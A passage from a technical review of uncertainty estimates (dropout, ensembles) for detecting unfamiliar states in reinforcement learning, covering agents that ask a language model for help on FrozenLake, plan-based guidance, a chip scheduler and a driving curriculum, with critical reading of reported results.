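The same group's follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a threshold, which it set at the average uncertainty of the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this rule raises a false alarm in 16% of familiar states. The test environments moved step by step away from the training one, by shifting the start and goal in a grid or the landing pad in Lunar Lander. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that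 cause an alarm:

| Task | Bootstrapped heads | Dropout with a learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.67 to 0.96 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| Lunar Lander | Up to 0.90 | 0.28 to 0.48 |

If half the states are unfamiliar, a detector that always raises the alarm scores 0.67. Dropout scored lower than that in Lunar Lander, and the heads scored no higher in the grid closest to the training grid. The heads improved as the environment differed more from the training environment, but dropout showed no such pattern. Between two successive changes to the grid, dropout's uncertainty fell sharply even though the agent's reward also fell.

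Dropout did better in one later comparison. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics of CartPole and Pendulum, for example by multiplying gravity or the length of the pole. They included DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar state has a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5:

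| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Each figure is the method's best result across many altered versions of the task, so all of them overstate typical performance. Even in its best Pendulum run, dropout's score exceeded the alarm threshold during normal play, especially mid-episode. The ensemble was the most consistent method across repeated trials of both tasks.

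The best detector also depends on what has changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in Lunar Lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A measure of how densely the training data covered a state was best at detecting a stuck engine control. Another detector was best at detecting changed physics, but with a trade-off in how quickly it raised the alarm.

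### Consulting a language model

The agents of Monteiro and colleagues have finished learning and have no teacher, so they turn to a language model when they are uncertain. The method, called ASK, needs no further training of either the agent or the language model. At every step the agent does the following:

1. Its policy proposes a move.
2. It computes its total uncertainty (mutual information plus average entropy) from 100 dropout passes.
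3. If the total reaches a fixed threshold, it sends the language model a short description of its situation.
4. It takes the model's move if the reply is a valid one, and otherwise keeps its own.

The description lists the positions of the agent and the goal, the four neighbouring tiles and the tile beyond each. It also includes the policy's move, labelled as an autopilot suggestion, so the language model can confirm or overrule it.

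The test environment was FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a square grid without stepping into a hole. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the share of successful crossings. For each map size the researchers made 300 layouts and used 100 each for training, choosing settings and testing. They trained the policies for 20 million steps with PPO, a standard actor-critic method. The language models were seven versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

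They searched for the best threshold between 0.10 and 1.20, separately for each model and map size. With four possible moves, total uncertainty can't exceed 1.39. The table gives the average threshold for maps of the training size, and then the average reward over 100 test episodes:

| | Policy alone | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | – | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
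| **New layouts, same size as in training** | | | | | | | | |
| 6×6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7×7 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 8×8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| **Smaller maps, policy trained on 8×8** | | | | | | | | |
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
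| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

On maps of the familiar size, asking made no real difference. The agents that did as well as the policy alone almost always made the same moves as the policy, even those that consulted the language model on half their steps. The largest drop, from 0.79 to 0.71 with the 3-billion-parameter model, occurred where the language model overruled the policy most often on those maps. With 100 episodes per agent, this drop could be due to chance.

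The thresholds show that when an agent should ask for help depends on the quality of the helper's advice as well as on the agent's uncertainty. The models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave poor advice, so the best thresholds for asking them were high enough to suppress most questions. The largest model had the lowest threshold.

On smaller maps, the policy almost never reached the goal alone, but it succeeded with help from the two largest language models. Although this is the method's main success, it provides little evidence that the trigger can choose when to ask. The agent consulted the language model on 100% of its steps in every one of these tests, so an agent that always asked would have behaved identically without computing any uncertainty.

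It is also unclear whether the trigger produced the 100%. The agents paired with five of the seven models never asked for help and never reached the goal on the 7×7 maps set aside for choosing settings, but they asked at every step on the 7×7 test maps. Both sets of maps come from the same source, so a fixed threshold should not go from never triggering a request to always triggering one. The test runs may have used different thresholds, or none.

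Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the policy and the language model succeed only together, because language models alone scored close to zero. But those scores come from maps of the training size. On the smaller maps, the language model chose every move and the policy only suggested moves. The two successful language models overruled about half of these suggestions.

### Committing to a plan

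A language model that answers one step at a time can send an agent round in circles. On the small maps, every episode with the 7-billion-parameter model lasted exactly 61 steps without reaching the goal. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, therefore ask a language model for a whole route. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

1. From the first step, a language model with 2 billion parameters builds a plan in the background, one move at a time, while a simple hand-written simulator works out where each move leads.
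2. The agent checks in the simulator that the plan is possible, avoids the holes and reaches the goal. If it fails, the language model revises it.
3. Meanwhile the policy controls the agent. If its uncertainty exceeds 0.1, the agent stops and waits for the plan, up to a time limit.
4. When a plan is ready, the language model guides the agent back to the nearest point on the route if the agent has moved away from it.
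5. The agent follows the rest of the plan without consulting the policy, and replans if it ends up somewhere unexpected.

The uncertainty score is the mutual information, without the average entropy that ASK adds. The threshold is just above 0.09, the policy's average score on a separate set of layouts. An average does not determine how often scores exceed it, so this rule does not fix the false-alarm rate the way a percentile of past scores does.

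They compared PACT with ASK and with SayCan, an earlier method in which a language model proposes each move and the agent's value estimates rate it. All of them used the same small language model. One version of the map was slippery, so the agent did not always move in the direction it chose. The table gives the average reward, with the share of moves that involved the language model in brackets:

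| Method | 6×6 | 6×6, slippery | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 (28%) | 0.93 (58%) | 1.00 (81%) |
| Policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| ASK | 0.89 (97%) | 0.63 (27%) | 0.74 (29%) |
| SayCan | 0.88 (60%) | 0.53 (60%) | 0.62 (73%) |
| Language model alone | 0.47 (100%) | 0.47 (100%) | 0.42 (100%) |

With this small model, ASK did no better than the policy it was meant to help in any of the three settings, and PACT did best in all of them. Gavenski and colleagues attribute PACT's lead to committing to a route, because on the slippery map SayCan used the language model about as often as PACT but scored 0.53 against PACT's 0.93. Commitment does have a clear advantage over step-by-step advice, since the agent can test a whole route before its first move and later advice can't make it abandon a good one.

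But PACT also had a simulator, which the other methods lacked. With a full map and a simulator of the ice, an ordinary search algorithm would find a safe route on any solvable non-slippery map without a language model. The experiment did not separate the benefit of committing to a plan from the benefit of checking it. It also did not test PACT without its trigger, which decides only when the agent waits. Without the trigger, the language model would still have controlled many moves, because a finished plan takes over even if the policy is certain.

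### A chip scheduler and a driving curriculum

One recent use outside games is controlling computer chips. In *Active Imitation Learning for Thermal- and Kernel-Aware LFM Inference*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) schedule the work of running a language model on a simulated processor with 64 cores in stacked layers, which make the chip hard to cool. Moving work to a cooler core keeps the chip from overheating but takes time, because the new core has to fetch the data again.

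An accurate statistical model, the "oracle", can predict which moves are worthwhile, but consulting it at every decision adds 24.6% to the running time. The researchers trained a small dropout network to imitate it. The network acts by itself when the variance of its passes is low and asks the oracle when the variance exceeds a threshold. It matched the oracle's accuracy to within a percentage point (96.7% against 97.3%) and added only 3.2% to the running time. The threshold controlled the risk:

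| Threshold | Emergency interventions (%) | Temperature violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 6.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 5.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 4.8 | 0.92 |

Raising the threshold to as much as 0.15 made the agent ask less often and did no measurable harm. At 0.30, violations were 13 times as common. When the agent could not ask at all, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the peak temperature rose from 75.1 to 81.4 °C. The experiment shows that access to the oracle helps, but Shen and colleagues did not compare their trigger with one that asks equally often at random.

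Marvi and colleagues used the score to create difficult situations instead of avoiding them. Their simulated drivers learn in traffic made up of copies of themselves. In each episode, half of the drivers receive an extra reward for making the three nearest drivers more uncertain. The reward is the average change in those neighbours' five-pass dropout scores since the previous step. If the reward were the score itself, a driver could earn it just by staying near others who were already uncertain.

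If one neighbour's score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 while the other two stay the same, the driver receives 0.1 and then loses about 0.07, so it can't profit by repeatedly raising and lowering the same neighbour's score. But it could avoid the loss by driving away before the neighbour recovers, since only the nearest three count.

Drivers trained with the extra reward reached their goal without a collision in 99.41% of cases on Waymo's driving data, against 99.29% for drivers trained without it. The gap was wider on two datasets that neither group had trained on (99.12% against 97.97%, and 82.39% against 78.03%). The drivers trained with the extra reward had slightly more collisions overall on the Waymo data (2.25% against 1.92%), and Marvi and colleagues attribute their better score to fewer unfinished trips. Three other methods of making drivers' behaviour more varied, which did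 not target uncertainty, scored lower than ordinary training on all three datasets.

The study also provides some of the best evidence that a dropout score can predict failure. The researchers sorted 113,000 trips by uncertainty. In the lowest tenth, 1.0% of drivers collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 15.0% in the highest tenth. A simple formula fitted to training data converted the score into a failure probability accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points on average. A designer could use that probability to set a threshold, based on how bad a failure is compared with a needless handover. If a failure is ten times as bad, the car should hand over when the predicted probability passes 10%. But these figures describe whole trips, and a trigger would have to act on the score at a given moment during the trip, early enough to prevent the failure. The figures also don't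 separate the effect of ignorance from that of hard traffic, in which even an experienced driver would fail more often.

### Why designers still choose dropout

Ensembles have beaten dropout in most of these detection tests, but the 2026 studies still use dropout. Marvi and colleagues say they use it because it takes only five passes through one network and avoids training additional networks. They mention ensembles as a possible replacement. Monteiro and colleagues value it because an agent can get an uncertainty score from an existing policy.

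Marvi and colleagues found that adding dropout to the ordinary drivers, without the uncertainty reward, lowered their success rate from 99.29% to 98.50%, roughly doubling the share of failures. The uncertainty reward more than made up for this loss in their case. An agent that uses its uncertainty score only to ask for help would have to gain at least as much from that help as it loses from dropout.

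The Bayesian derivation applies to networks trained with dropout, so it doesn't support avoiding this drawback by training a policy without dropout and switching it on afterwards. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021), which is about keeping aircraft apart, defines the method in the same way. Gavenski and colleagues built dropout layers with a rate of 0.2 into their policy. ASK's network is described as "already-trained", but it is unclear whether that training included dropout. ASK's policies scored the same as PACT's on the 6×6 and 8×8 maps, so they may have had the same design.

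Switching dropout on only after training can make a common state look more uncertain than a rare one, as the earlier two-state example shows. State A, worth 10, made up 90% of the data, and state B was worth 0. Training with dropout at a rate of 0.2 gave a variance of 0.16 for A and 12.96 for B. Without dropout, training by gradient descent from weights of zero ends with a bias of 3.3, a weight of 6.7 for A's unit and one of −3.3 for B's, however common each state is. If the designer then switches dropout on at the same rate, the variance is 11.1 for A and 2.8 for B, so A looks four times as uncertain as B.

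Ordinary training never penalises the variance, so the data don't affect where it is small. The score measures only how much the output depends on individual units. In a large network, that dependence may still be stronger on unfamiliar inputs, but a designer would have to check this on states known to be familiar or unfamiliar. If the policy can't be retrained, a safer option is to record its moves and train a separate dropout network to copy them, much as the 2021 advice method did with its teacher. This requires training an extra network, which dropout was supposed to avoid.
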